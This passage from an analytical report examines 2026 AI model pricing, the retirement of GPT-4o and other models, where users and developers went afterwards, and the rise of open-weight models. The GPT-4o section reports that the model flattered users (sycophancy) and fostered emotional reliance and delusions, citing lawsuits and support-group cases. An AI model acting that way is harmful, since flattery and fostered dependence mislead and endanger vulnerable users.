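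Such figures are consistent with the increases above. They measure how quickly the price falls for work that used to need a flagship model, which matters a great deal to someone who can now use Luna instead. But the company reading scanned documents was already using one of the cheapest models, so it benefits only if the price of the cheapest adequate model falls. For about half of 2026, that price was rising at both Anthropic and Google.

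### Open-weight models, flagships and subscriptions

By September 2026, cheap closed models were close in price to a leading small Chinese model. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at $0.15 / $0.60 off-peak and twice that at peak hours. On DeepSeek's own service, the workload would cost $270 a month at off-peak rates or $540 at peak rates. The same workload cost $2,000 on Haiku 4.5 at the time, so a Claude customer could save at least $1,460 a month by switching. Since October, Haiku 5.5 has been slightly cheaper than DeepSeek for short prompts if it uses few thinking tokens.

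Among larger models the difference is much bigger:

| Larger model | List price | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (August 2026) | $10.00 / $50.00 | $20,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | $8.00 / $40.00 | $16,000 |
| Claude Opus 5 (August 2026) | $5.00 / $25.00 | $10,000 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (December 2026) | $4.00 / $20.00 | $8,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, peak hours (September 2026) | $1.32 / $3.96 | $2,112 |
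| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, off-peak (September 2026) | $0.66 / $1.98 | $1,056 |

These models differ in capability and in how many tokens they will use. A customer who finds DeepSeek good enough could still save thousands of dollars a month here, but only if the alternative is a large closed model.

Flagship prices have no single trend. Anthropic's Opus line fell from $15 / $75 in 2024 to $5 / $25, but the company has since added the Fable models above it at twice that price. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at $10 / $50 and charges a fifth less for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to its November price list. Google's flagship prices have risen. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 / $10 for ordinary prompts, and the price of Carbon doubled from $2 / $10 to $4 / $20 on December 1, when its introductory offer ended.

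Subscribers don't see these rates directly. They care about how much use their monthly fee buys. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed their limits as newer models consume far more tokens on long tasks. If a provider lowers a limit, or a new model uses it up faster, subscribers get less for the same fee. In July, OpenAI's subscribers got more for the same fee, because OpenAI kept their allowances the same but counted use of Luna and its mid-range model, Terra, less heavily against them.

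Anthropic has also begun to mix subscriptions with usage billing. Since October it has given subscribers to Max, its more expensive individual plans, $100 or $200 a month to spend on the API, and teams up to $500 to share. Willison called this generous because the Max credit equals the subscription fee. But unused credit expires each month, and anyone who wants more has to pay by the token. OpenAI instead lets people use their subscription to its coding service, Codex, for personal API projects, which Willison thinks is a better deal for heavy users.

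Some users still pay nothing. Google offers limited free use of its Flash-Lite models through the API, and in return it uses what people send to improve its products. Anthropic includes Haiku 5.5 in its free app. A higher API price therefore needn't push out a hobbyist who makes a few requests a day, but a business with a million emails to process can't rely on limited free use.

### Why small models got cheaper in 2026

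OpenAI attributes the July price cut to a drop in the cost of running its models for customers. It had GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest model at the time, rewrite some of the low-level code that runs on its chips, which helped cut that cost by 20%. Sol also designed and ran experiments that made token generation more than 15% more efficient. OpenAI also credits agents that repeat less of their work and better routing of requests.

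These gains explain only part of Luna's 80% price cut. If the two measured improvements are independent and apply fully to Luna, they reduce its cost by about 30%. OpenAI gives no figures for the rest. It also cut Terra's price by only 20% and left Sol's unchanged, even though it reported the serving gains for Sol. Luna may have benefited from other improvements, but it seems more likely that OpenAI launched it at a price well above cost and then decided it couldn't keep that price.

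Competition is the obvious explanation for the price cuts. Axios reported that cheaper Chinese open-weight models had put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to show that their own models were worth the extra money. The cuts are consistent with this, since they were deepest for simple, high-volume work, where buyers have the least reason to pay for the best model. But this is a reporter's interpretation of the market, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention Chinese competitors.

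Companies that sell closed models also compete with each other. OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna on September 22 at $0.10 / $0.50. It described the price as permanent and attributed it to further improvements in serving and caching. Fifteen days later, Anthropic launched Haiku 5.5 at the same rates for prompts up to 100,000 tokens, a tenth of what Haiku 4.5 cost. The two companies are unlikely to have identical costs, so Anthropic was presumably matching OpenAI's price. Open-weight models may still have played an indirect role by forcing OpenAI to lower its price first.

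Anthropic has previously based prices on something other than cost. In October 2024 it announced Haiku 3.5 at the same price as Haiku 3, then quadrupled the price two weeks later. The company said that the model had beaten its former flagship on many benchmarks and that the new price would "reflect its increase in intelligence" (Tech.co, *Anthropic’s New Claude Haiku AI Tool Has Increased in Price Already*, 2024). A month later it cut the price by 20% (Willison, *Claude 3.5 Haiku price drops by 20%*). If a company can charge that much more for a better small model when it has little competition, lower serving costs alone won't guarantee low prices.

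Competition alone does not easily explain Google's prices. Google faced the same Chinese models in July 2026, yet it launched 3.5 Flash-Lite at a higher price than 3.1 Flash-Lite. It could point to the newer model's better results, including 54% on a test of command-line work, against 31% for the older model, as 9to5Google reported. Google has competed more through temporary discounts. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists Gemini 3.8 Flash at $0.75 / $3.75 until the end of December and at twice that from January 1, 2027. A customer whom Google moved from 2.5 Pro to 3.8 Flash on December 1 will therefore get the lower rate for one month.

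## What users did when models were retired

Most of the software projects tracked so far stayed with the company that retired their model. There is much less evidence about people who use AI through an app, including those who lost access to GPT-4o, whose retirement set off a protest in 38 languages.

### GPT-4o's two removals from ChatGPT

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for the next 451 days. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. Old conversations reopened in GPT-5. The next day, after many complaints, chief executive Sam Altman said the model would come back. By August 12 all paying users had it again, and Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, as Willison recorded in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (2025). Altman also admitted that withdrawing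 models so suddenly had been a mistake, according to Platformer.

Free users never got GPT-4o back, so the first removal affected far more people than the second. At the time of the first removal, ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, most of them on GPT-4o by default. By February 2026 it had more than 800 million, according to *OpenAI’s 4o Valentine’s breakup*, an article in the technology newsletter Sources. New users could have replaced some who left, but a mass departure would probably have shown up in the total.

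Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, gave OpenAI one reason to retire GPT-4o. According to To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model*, a licensed copy of a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI had shown ChatGPT users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and used their preferences to train updates to the model. People often prefer answers that agree with them, so this training can reward flattery. In *Expanding on sycophancy*, OpenAI said user feedback had probably contributed to the excessive flattery of the April 2025 update, which it withdrew. Its tests had missed the problem. Most evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it.

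The other concern was emotional reliance. In early 2026 a California judge consolidated 13 lawsuits against OpenAI over ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, had mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else. The Human Line Project, a support group, had collected 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most of them involving GPT-4o. GPT-4o was the default on a very widely used chatbot for more than a year and would have featured in many cases anyway, so the count doesn't show how much worse it was than other models. Some users credit GPT-4o with helping them, including Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, who told the Journal that it had talked him out of a suicide attempt.

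OpenAI first tried to keep GPT-4o available while limiting the harm. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that from September 2025, ChatGPT could switch models partway through a conversation when the subject was sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had picked. In October, Altman said that GPT-4o was harming some users but that paying adults would keep it, at least for now.

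On January 29, 2026, OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13. OpenAI said it had earlier restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming, and because they liked its warmth. It said it had since improved the personality of its newer models and let users adjust their tone. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

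Estimates of how many people that percentage represents differ by a factor of eight. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, applied it to an estimated 100 million daily users and got about 100,000 people. Sources that applied it to 800 million weekly users got 800,000. The first method better fits OpenAI's wording, which described daily use, but it leaves out people who used GPT-4o only occasionally.

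The percentage is also a poor measure of how many people would have liked to use the model, because use was low partly as a result of OpenAI's own decisions. By January, only subscribers paying at least $20 a month could choose the model, and they had to pick it from a submenu for every new chat.

### Where GPT-4o's users went

Nobody seems to have measured how many people left ChatGPT after either removal. OpenAI could estimate it from cancelled subscriptions and inactive accounts, but it doesn't appear to have published a figure. The share of users displaced, *m* in the earlier formula, is therefore unknown for the most famous retirement.

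Users who did nothing stayed with OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, old conversations and custom GPTs (specialised chatbots that users build inside ChatGPT) now continue in newer models. Business and education customers could keep GPT-4o in their custom GPTs until April 3. The newer models have safeguards aimed at the problems with GPT-4o. Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications, told Sources that ChatGPT now blocks answers that encourage users to have relationships only with AI. It also refuses to tell people whether to leave their spouse.

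PC Gamer's *People with AI partners are looking for a 'new home'* (2026) found that people with AI partners who gave one another advice on social media recommended Claude more often than not. The person behind one TikTok account, Code and Chaos, had moved their AI boyfriend to Claude after the August removal and sent viewers to a paid page for instructions. A Texas teacher called Brandie, whose story appeared in Sources, transferred her chatbot's memories to Claude. She cancelled her $20 ChatGPT subscription and paid $130 for Anthropic's top plan, so price clearly wasn't why she left.

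The people interviewed for *Large Language Lovers* (2026), a study of AI companionship, generally moved their companion to a new platform by copying over its long memory logs and custom instructions. Many said the companion had encouraged the move. But the copy may not feel like the same companion, because the old model's way of talking doesn't transfer. One member of the Reddit community analyzed in *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) thought it was almost impossible to transfer their own companion to GPT-5, though they wrote that some people had managed it.

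Moving to Claude didn't guarantee that users could keep their new model either. Code and Chaos recommended Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had promised not to retire before November 24, 2026. Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026) now lists Opus 4.5's retirement alongside GPT-4o's. People who left OpenAI to avoid losing a companion again may have delayed that loss by less than a year.

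Others kept using GPT-4o by setting up their own versions through the API, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported, as Willison had predicted in August. OpenAI had offered ChatGPT's version to developers as "chatgpt-4o-latest", but withdrew it on February 17, four days after the retirement. The newest version left on the API dated from November 2024. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o Model* (2026) reported that fans thought it a poor substitute for the more communicative ChatGPT version. The API versions will also shut down on January 14, 2027, eleven months after the ChatGPT retirement.

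The people whose moves journalists described in detail went to a general-purpose assistant. Others who wanted a partner or confidant may have chosen dedicated companion apps, which vary in safety, but there is no reliable count of how many did. Running a model at home was less attractive because, as PC Gamer noted, it takes a lot of computing power and limits how much of a conversation the model can take into account. That limit is a serious drawback for someone who wants a companion to remember them.

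### What the protest shows about leaving

The protesters organised under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts on X, written within nine days of the first removal. Two researchers read and coded every post. About 27% of posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks, and some did both.

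Few users wrote about moving to another service. Lai attributes this to many users seeing their companion as inseparable from the model. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote. When an earlier companion app, Soulmate, shut down, some of its users tried to recreate their companions on other services, which makes sense only if they thought a companion could survive the move. If Lai is right, the most attached users may have been less likely to leave ChatGPT than their anger suggested, because no other service had the model they wanted either.

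Wu's study is much larger, covering 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, a period that includes the final retirement. Wu used an AI model to sort the posts and found that 2.3% of those clear enough to classify were mainly about alternatives. Even these included people discussing how to keep using GPT-4o through the API. But in 28% of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, users said that nothing else was equivalent, so many had apparently considered replacements and rejected them.

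The 2.3% is a share of posts, so it doesn't show that about 2% of users left. The average account wrote almost ten posts, and someone who has happily switched to Claude has little reason to keep posting under a hashtag that demands GPT-4o's return. Even if every account belonged to a current user, the sample would cover about 6% of GPT-4o's remaining users on the lower estimate and less than 1% on the higher one. Wu also hasn't finished checking the coding. So far one person has recoded 200 posts for the reasons they give, but the sorting by topic, which produced the 2.3%, hasn't been checked in this way.

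Only one of these studies asked people who had left. *GPT-4o Community Impact Survey* (Duchesne and Xu, 2025) collected 645 usable responses in December 2025, including 124 from people who had quit ChatGPT. Of those 124, 97% gave automatic switching between models as a reason, 80% called it the main reason, and 92% said restrictive guardrails contributed.

These people left while any subscriber could still choose GPT-4o, so the February retirement can't be why they left. They objected mostly to a safeguard. This complicates the choice between repairing a risky model and retiring it, because a repair can also drive users away, and those who leave may be the ones who most often have the conversations it was designed for. Among respondents who still used GPT-4o, 92% said ChatGPT had switched models when they shared personal experiences or feelings, and 77% said they had begun to avoid personal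 or difficult topics, an effect OpenAI can't have intended.

The survey can't show how common any of this was. Duchesne and Xu recruited through #keep4o and a Reddit forum for complaints about ChatGPT, and they disclose that they belong to the campaign and rely on GPT-4o themselves. People who left because they were bored, or who liked GPT-5, had little reason to answer. But the survey does show that some users tried other models without leaving GPT-4o. Of the respondents with a disability or health condition who still used GPT-4o, 90% had tried to replace it, with models including Claude, Gemini and Grok. About 95% of those who tried found nothing adequate.

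For some of these users, losing the model may be harmful whatever they use next. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review, found reports of distress, isolation and grief when companies shut down companion AIs, wiped their memories or imposed content filters. The earlier formula leaves out this harm. Including it would make retirements look somewhat worse, particularly sudden ones.

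### Developers usually stay

Developers leave a better record, because many of them work in public. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that moved software off models retired by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The search produced 22,555 changes made between 2024 and September 2026, and Kim could match 5,139 of them to a particular retirement. Of these, 2,236 concerned a model that had already shut down and named its replacement:

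| What the developers did | Share of changes |
|---|---|
| Stayed with the provider that retired the model | 68–74% |
| Added a second provider and kept the first | 16% |
| Switched to a different provider | 8% |

Two people checked a sample of 300 changes by hand. Many were not real migrations, but among the real ones that named a replacement, the share that switched was again 8%.

Staying with the same provider takes little work. For a typical application that only sends prompts to a model, the repair took six new lines of code, and most developers just replaced the old model's name with a new one. They were also often in a hurry. Kim estimates that 82% of migrations came after the shutdown date, though not all of those applications had visibly failed. One app for identifying dog breeds, for example, hid the error and labeled every dog a golden retriever. Providers also make staying easier.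 OpenAI tells customers that they can ask Codex, its coding agent, to move a project to the recommended replacement.

The data modestly support the earlier argument that a retirement prompts customers to compare competitors. Of the developers who moved before the shutdown, 13% switched provider, compared with 7% of those who moved afterwards. Kim treats these rates as the same, and the difference may be due to chance, but it is also what we would expect if people with time to plan shop around more. If so, longer notice would prevent a lot of broken software but slightly increase switching. Kim thinks this trade-off is worthwhile because providers would still keep nearly all of these customers.

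For these projects, 8% is probably too high an estimate of displacement to weaker safeguards, because it includes moves between well-guarded closed models, such as from Claude to GPT, and moves that developers would have made anyway. In the invented example, a retirement did net harm if displacement exceeded 20%, so retirements like these would be a net improvement. But when the destination was dangerous enough, even 1% displacement caused net harm, and Kim's headline figures don't separate open-weight destinations from closed ones.

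The projects also don't represent AI use as a whole. All of them have public code, and Kim could find a migration only if the developer mentioned the old model when saving the change. The study leaves out abandoned projects and private companies like Lindy. Kim also gives no separate switching rate for Claude 3 Haiku, whose recommended replacement cost four times as much. Customers may have had much less reason to leave after the typical retirement in the study than after that one.

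### The January 2027 shutdowns

A larger test is under way. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) reports that OpenAI set that date for shutting down 17 model versions on its API, including versions of GPT-4 and o1 and the original GPT-4o from May 2024. Batista's *Fim de uma era* (2026) later confirmed that the GPT-4 and o1 shutdowns had gone ahead. On October 14, OpenAI announced that it would shut down the later versions of GPT-4o on January 14, 2027, along with GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. Developers who had met the October deadline by switching to a later version of GPT-4o gained about 12 weeks.

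OpenAI gave three months' notice for the January retirements, half of what it promises unless these four models count as specialised variants. They don't seem to, because OpenAI's examples of such variants are versions tuned for chat, coding or deep research. Other models in the same schedule get the full six months. OpenAI deprecated GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.1 on October 1, and both run until April 1.

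The remaining exception is for safety and compliance. It might apply to GPT-4o, because OpenAI officials had worried about that model's harms. But OpenAI doesn't cite the exception in the schedule, and those worries wouldn't explain the short notice for GPT-4.1, so OpenAI appears to have broken its own rule.

OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest current model, as the replacement for all four. Luna will be an improvement for many of these customers and costs less than GPT-4o mini. People who moved to the API to keep a companion will get another new personality, and this time they have no older OpenAI service to switch to.

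### Fine-tuned models end with their base model

When OpenAI shuts down a base model, every version that developers have fine-tuned from it stops working the same day. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on one's own examples, such as thousands of past support tickets with the correct replies. This produces a set of changes to the base model's weights, which work only with those weights. OpenAI also keeps the fine-tuned model on its own servers, so the customer can't move it elsewhere.

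Normally a customer would take the same examples and train a newer model. OpenAI is closing that route to customers who use its self-serve platform:

- Since May 7, 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model can't start.
- Since July 2, organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days can't train another.
- From January 6, 2027, nobody can create a new training job there.

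Existing fine-tuned models will keep working after January 6 until their base models retire, which for GPT-4o mini is eight days later. Users of a fine-tuned GPT-4o mini can train a replacement before fine-tuning ends, if OpenAI still offers a suitable base model, but the replacement will also stop working when its base model retires.

Kim's data show how much more work these customers face:

| Type of application | Files changed (median) | Lines added (median) |
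|---|---|---|
| Sends prompts only | 2 | 6 |
| Agent that uses tools | 5 | 63 |
| Searches a collection of documents | 7 | 155 |
| Uses a fine-tuned model | 14 | 693 |

The last row is based on only 62 changes. Among the changes that the two checkers confirmed as real, the three more complex types differed less. Still, a customer who has to rebuild this much has less reason to stay with the same provider than one who can just change one name.

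The obvious alternative is an open-weight model, which the customer could train on the same examples and keep, without ever facing this deadline again. The customer could also use a newer closed model that does the job well enough without extra training, or fine-tune a competitor's closed model, as the company on Google's forum did with Gemini, and risk losing it the same way.

There seems to be no evidence yet of which route most fine-tuned applications take. They made up about 2% of Kim's sample, and the study doesn't report their destinations separately and ends before the October shutdown. Even if many of them move to open weights, the effect on safety may be small, because a model trained to answer support tickets for one company isn't an obvious tool for misuse. Losing an outside filter matters more if the public uses the application to discuss health or money.

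### Researchers lose the model they studied

Researchers often need an old model that a more capable successor can't replace. They need last year's model to test whether a new one gives better medical advice, and they have to put the same questions to the same version to check whether an earlier result was a fluke.

Many published results already fail this requirement. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) found that a third of papers using closed models depend on one that has since shut down. The true share is probably higher, because only 14% of references to the major providers' models gave an exact version. Nearly a third couldn't be traced to any dated version, often because the researchers wrote only "ChatGPT".

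Model retirements cause the same problem in medicine. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) examined 8,931 mentions of AI models in biomedical papers. In 41.6%, the model's retirement date fell within two years of publication, and in 2.9% the model was retired before the paper came out. Of the 172 papers that cited Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a third appeared after Anthropic had retired it. A doctor who reads one of those papers can't check the result on local patients' records.

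The loss of GPT-4o is a particular problem for safety research. During much of the controversy, ChatGPT users were talking to the version OpenAI offered as "chatgpt-4o-latest", and Wu notes that OpenAI never released a fixed copy of its later form. Outside researchers can't query it through the ordinary API to test why people grew so attached to it, or whether it encouraged delusions more than its successors do. They can study the November 2024 version until January 14, but it may differ in the behaviours they want to test. Nobody will be able to rerun Wu's analysis of the #keep4o posts exactly either, because Wu sorted them with GPT-4o mini, which shuts down on the same day.

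Researchers who switch to open-weight models for this reason aren't much of a safety concern in themselves. They usually want to measure a model rather than rely on it, and a model's faults are easier to find when the version is stable. But their switch adds to the demand for open weights for a reason unrelated to price.

### Hosts retire open-weight models too

An open-weight model is permanent only for someone who has a copy. People who use one through a hosted service depend on the host much as Claude customers depend on Anthropic. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) tested 15 hosted models between May 30 and June 11, 2026. By August 17, ten were no longer available. As a result, the researchers could no longer find out whether the models, the host or their own software had caused the failures they had recorded with DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models.

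In June, the cloud platform Heroku (2026) announced that it would retire nine open-weight models from Chinese companies on July 15: two versions of MiniMax M2, two of Kimi K2, two of GLM 4.7, two of Qwen3, and DeepSeek V3.2. It told users of all nine to move to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. During the final month, each answer from an old model carried a warning that software could detect, as Kim recommends, and after that, requests to the old models failed.

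This retirement pushed users from Chinese models towards an American one, the opposite of Lindy's move. Heroku gave no reason, and its notice doesn't show how many customers followed the advice. Cases like this one weigh against the idea that retirements helped cause the growth in Chinese open-weight models. Google Cloud's retirement of 16 open-weight models the following month was more mixed, since it included one of OpenAI's as well as several Chinese ones.

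Heroku's customers had options that GPT-4o's users lacked. They could look for another host that ran the same weights. If they found one, the model would be unchanged, although its filters and default settings might differ. They could also download the weights and run the model themselves, after which no company could switch it off, replace it with a newer version or raise its price. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out that anyone with enough computing power can run a known version of an open-weight model again. The maker may still update the public files or take them down, so the user has to save a copy of the right version in advance.

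Wu found 976 posts in which GPT-4o users asked for long-term preservation or independent use of the model, including a release of its weights, but these were fewer than 2% of the classifiable posts. Many more, 11,613, asked for access to GPT-4o to be restored or maintained. Few private users could easily run a model of that kind themselves. Companies and universities are better placed to do it, but they have to maintain the machines and software. They also have to correct any faults that the model's maker discovers later, because an update to the hosted version won't reach their copy.

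## How far price explains the move to open-weight models

Open-weight models' share of tokens on OpenRouter rose from 31% in early December 2025 to 78% in late November 2026, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). Low prices explain much of that growth. There is far less evidence that price rises or retirements pushed users out of closed models. Open-weight models kept gaining share after OpenAI and Anthropic made their cheapest models much cheaper, and most of the growth seems to come from new automated work.

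### Tokens, spending and customers

OpenRouter has the longest record. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), its study with a16z mentioned earlier, covers more than 100 trillion tokens of use, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. By the end of that period, open-weight models accounted for about a third of all tokens. The share from Chinese open-weight models rose from as low as 1.2% to nearly 30% in some weeks, and averaged 13% over the year. Use jumped when models such as DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 came out and stayed up afterwards, which suggests that customers were not just trying them out.

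OpenRouter's 2026 study covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens, 25 times as many as in the year before. Open-weight models now handle most of the tokens, but closed models still account for nearly three-quarters of spending. These shares imply that customers pay roughly eight to ten times as much per token for closed models as for open-weight ones.

Use of closed models grew even as their share fell. OpenRouter processed 5.4 trillion tokens in the week of December 1, 2025, and 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026. Between those weeks, weekly use of closed models grew about 15-fold, from 3.7 trillion tokens to 55 trillion, while use of open-weight models grew more than 100-fold. Some customers surely left closed models during the year, but new use is so large that the totals can't show how many.

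Much of the press coverage is about Chinese models, most of which are open-weight. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*, citing the broadcaster CNBC, reports that they have had more than 30% of traffic every week since February 8, 2026, peaking at 46%, up from an average of 11% in 2025. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, also cites CNBC but gives 6% to 13% for February. The two figures presumably cover different customers or models, so neither is a reliable baseline.

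Vercel, a cloud company for web developers, runs a similar router called AI Gateway. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that open-weight models handled 29% of its tokens in June, up from 11% in April, but accounted for less than 4% of spending. The next edition reports 36% of tokens and nearly 9% of spending in July. Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026) reports 56% of tokens in August.

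Few of Vercel's customers accounted for the move to open-weight models. These models handled 29% of Vercel's tokens in June, but only about one in eight enterprise customers ran one in production, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026).

The share is smaller still among businesses in general. Fortune (2026) reported in September that only 3.6% of businesses on the payments platform Ramp use open-source or Chinese models. Ramp tracks what companies pay for, so it may miss a firm that runs an open-weight model through its ordinary cloud account. But it would have to miss a great many firms for the true figure to be near the token shares.

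Download counts are even harder to interpret, because someone may download a model and never run it, or run one copy for a million customers. Constellation Research notes that downloads showed developers' interest in open-weight models long before there was good evidence of production use.

### Why tokens are a poor count of users

The gap between tokens and customers exists mainly because agents use far more tokens than people do. An agent usually sends its earlier instructions, files and results back to the model at every step. In October 2026 the average request on OpenRouter carried 86,200 tokens if it came from an agent and about 3,500 if it came from a person. If a company moves one agent that makes 10,000 average-sized requests a day from Claude to DeepSeek, open-weight models gain as many tokens each day as they would from about 246,000 requests by people.

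Agents sent 19% of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025 and 79% in November 2026. OpenRouter identifies agents by behaviour, such as how often an account's key calls software tools and how quickly it sends requests, so a person may still be supervising some of them closely.

The prices that agents' owners pay suggest that cost matters a great deal for this work. In early January, they paid $1.00 per million tokens, compared with $0.82 for human users. By the week of November 9, they paid $0.12, compared with $0.41 for human users. Part of that fall reflects discounts for text that the host has already stored, because agents resend so much of it. But an average of $0.12 is hard to reach without also using very cheap models.

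Vercel's July figures show how much a few large customers can affect an average. The price per token across the whole gateway fell by 13.6%, but the median team's cost per token fell by only 2.9%. A quarter of teams cut their cost by more than 30%, while another quarter paid at least 20% more. Those who paid more had mostly been using cheap models. Many customers were therefore moving to more expensive models, so the fall in the average price doesn't show that customers in general were moving to cheaper ones.

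### Tasks and loyalty

In 2025, customers used the leading open-weight and closed models for different things. Programming and technology made up more than 80% of Claude's use on OpenRouter, according to Aubakirova and colleagues, while role-play and casual chat often made up more than two-thirds of DeepSeek's. Qwen, another Chinese family of open-weight models, was closer to Claude, with 40% to 60% of its tokens going to programming. These figures come from a classifier that OpenRouter ran on about 0.25% of prompts, and they are probably out of date because the use of agents has grown.

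These differences limit how much of DeepSeek's early growth could have come from people leaving Claude. Someone who chose DeepSeek for role-play in 2025 probably hadn't been paying Claude's prices for it.

Loyalty to a particular model is rare but lasting. About 40% of the people who started using Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 or Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 were still active in the fifth month, a far higher share than among those who started later. Aubakirova and colleagues think these early users had found the first model that could do a particular job and built their systems around it. They also found that some groups of DeepSeek users left and came back a few months later, perhaps after trying the alternatives.

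Firms also tend to concentrate their use on one model. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) combined OpenRouter data with records from Microsoft's cloud. In any month, more than half of firms used only one model, and most of the others used one model for over 90% of their work. When Anthropic released a new Sonnet, it mainly replaced earlier Sonnets, as the upgrade view would predict.

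Most traffic on routers moves off old models long before providers retire them. On Vercel's gateway, 81% of July's tokens ran on models that had not been there six months earlier. Providers usually keep a model for at least a year, so a typical retirement can directly affect only a small part of this traffic. The retirement may still matter a lot to the customers it affects, who are often the ones who least want to switch.

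### What price elasticity measures

Price elasticity is the usual way to describe how strongly customers respond to a price. For large changes, economists often calculate it as:

elasticity = ln(new use / old use) ÷ ln(old price / new price)

Suppose a company uses 100 million tokens a month at $1 per million, and the price halves. If the company then uses 200 million tokens, its elasticity is 1 and its bill is still $100. If it uses 230 million, its elasticity is 1.2 and the bill rises to $115. If it uses 141 million, its elasticity is 0.5 and the bill falls to $71.

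Displacement depends on a different quantity, the cross-price elasticity, which measures how much use of one product changes when the price of another changes. If Claude's price rises by 10% and use of DeepSeek rises by 2% as a result, the cross-price elasticity is about 0.2. A customer may sharply cut their use of Claude when its price rises but never switch to another model, because they can send shorter prompts or drop a feature instead.

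The widely reported 2026 figures are of the first kind. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that OpenRouter's measure was 5.5 in the second quarter, 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth up to November 16. Kedrosky's *Chart of the Day* (2026) traces the claim to an OpenRouter blog post about the Jevons paradox, in which people use much more of a resource when it gets cheaper.

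The elasticity of 1.2 is close to one, although Kedrosky writes that it is falling ever closer to zero. At one, spending stays flat when prices fall. In the latest four-week comparison, spending hardly changed while use rose by 39%.

OpenRouter's measure compares all paid use on the platform with the average price per token. It leaves out free models, subscriptions, resellers, direct purchases from AI companies and customers who bring their own API keys. It also doesn't separate the effect of prices from the effects of everything else that changed.

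The average price can fall and the open-weight share can rise even when no price changes and no customer switches models. For example, a router might have two customers who each use 100 million tokens, one paying $5 per million for a closed model and the other paying 20 cents per million for an open-weight model. If a new company then runs its agents on the open-weight model and uses 1.8 billion tokens, total use grows tenfold and the average price falls from $2.60 to 44 cents per million. The formula gives an elasticity of about 1.3, and the open-weight share rises from 50% to 95%.

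The second-quarter figure of 5.5 is also too high to be a plausible response to price, because it would mean that halving the price makes customers use 45 times as many tokens. More likely, use was growing quickly for other reasons while average prices barely moved. If use grows by 80% and the average price falls by 10%, the formula gives 5.6. Other data from the period fit this explanation. YipitData, a market research firm, found that the effective price of tokens fell only 6% between January and the end of May, and on Vercel the price rose by almost 20% in May and was flat in June.

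Average prices then fell much faster, by 23.2% on Vercel in August alone, and OpenRouter's measure declined. This doesn't necessarily mean customers had become less sensitive to price.

Three studies of earlier data got much lower figures by making different comparisons. Aubakirova and colleagues compared different models and found that a 10% lower price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. Demirer and colleagues compared hosts that offered the same model at different prices from day to day. In a student paper at New York University, *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, Lisk (2026) grouped each company's models into flagship, balanced and value tiers and followed them for 27 weeks.

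| Study | What it compares | Price elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Aubakirova and colleagues | Different models | 0.05–0.07 |
| Lisk | One company's tier over time | About 0.8 |
| Demirer and colleagues | Hosts of the same model | Just above 1 |
| EconoTimes, from OpenRouter | All paid use against the average price | 5.5, then 1.6, then 1.2 |

Only Lisk estimated switching between open-weight and closed models. When one of the large product groups became 10% more expensive, use of each rival of the same kind (open-weight or closed) rose by about 1.3% on average, while use of each rival of the other kind rose by less than 0.1%. So a customer who left a closed model because of its price was much more likely to choose another closed model than an open-weight one.

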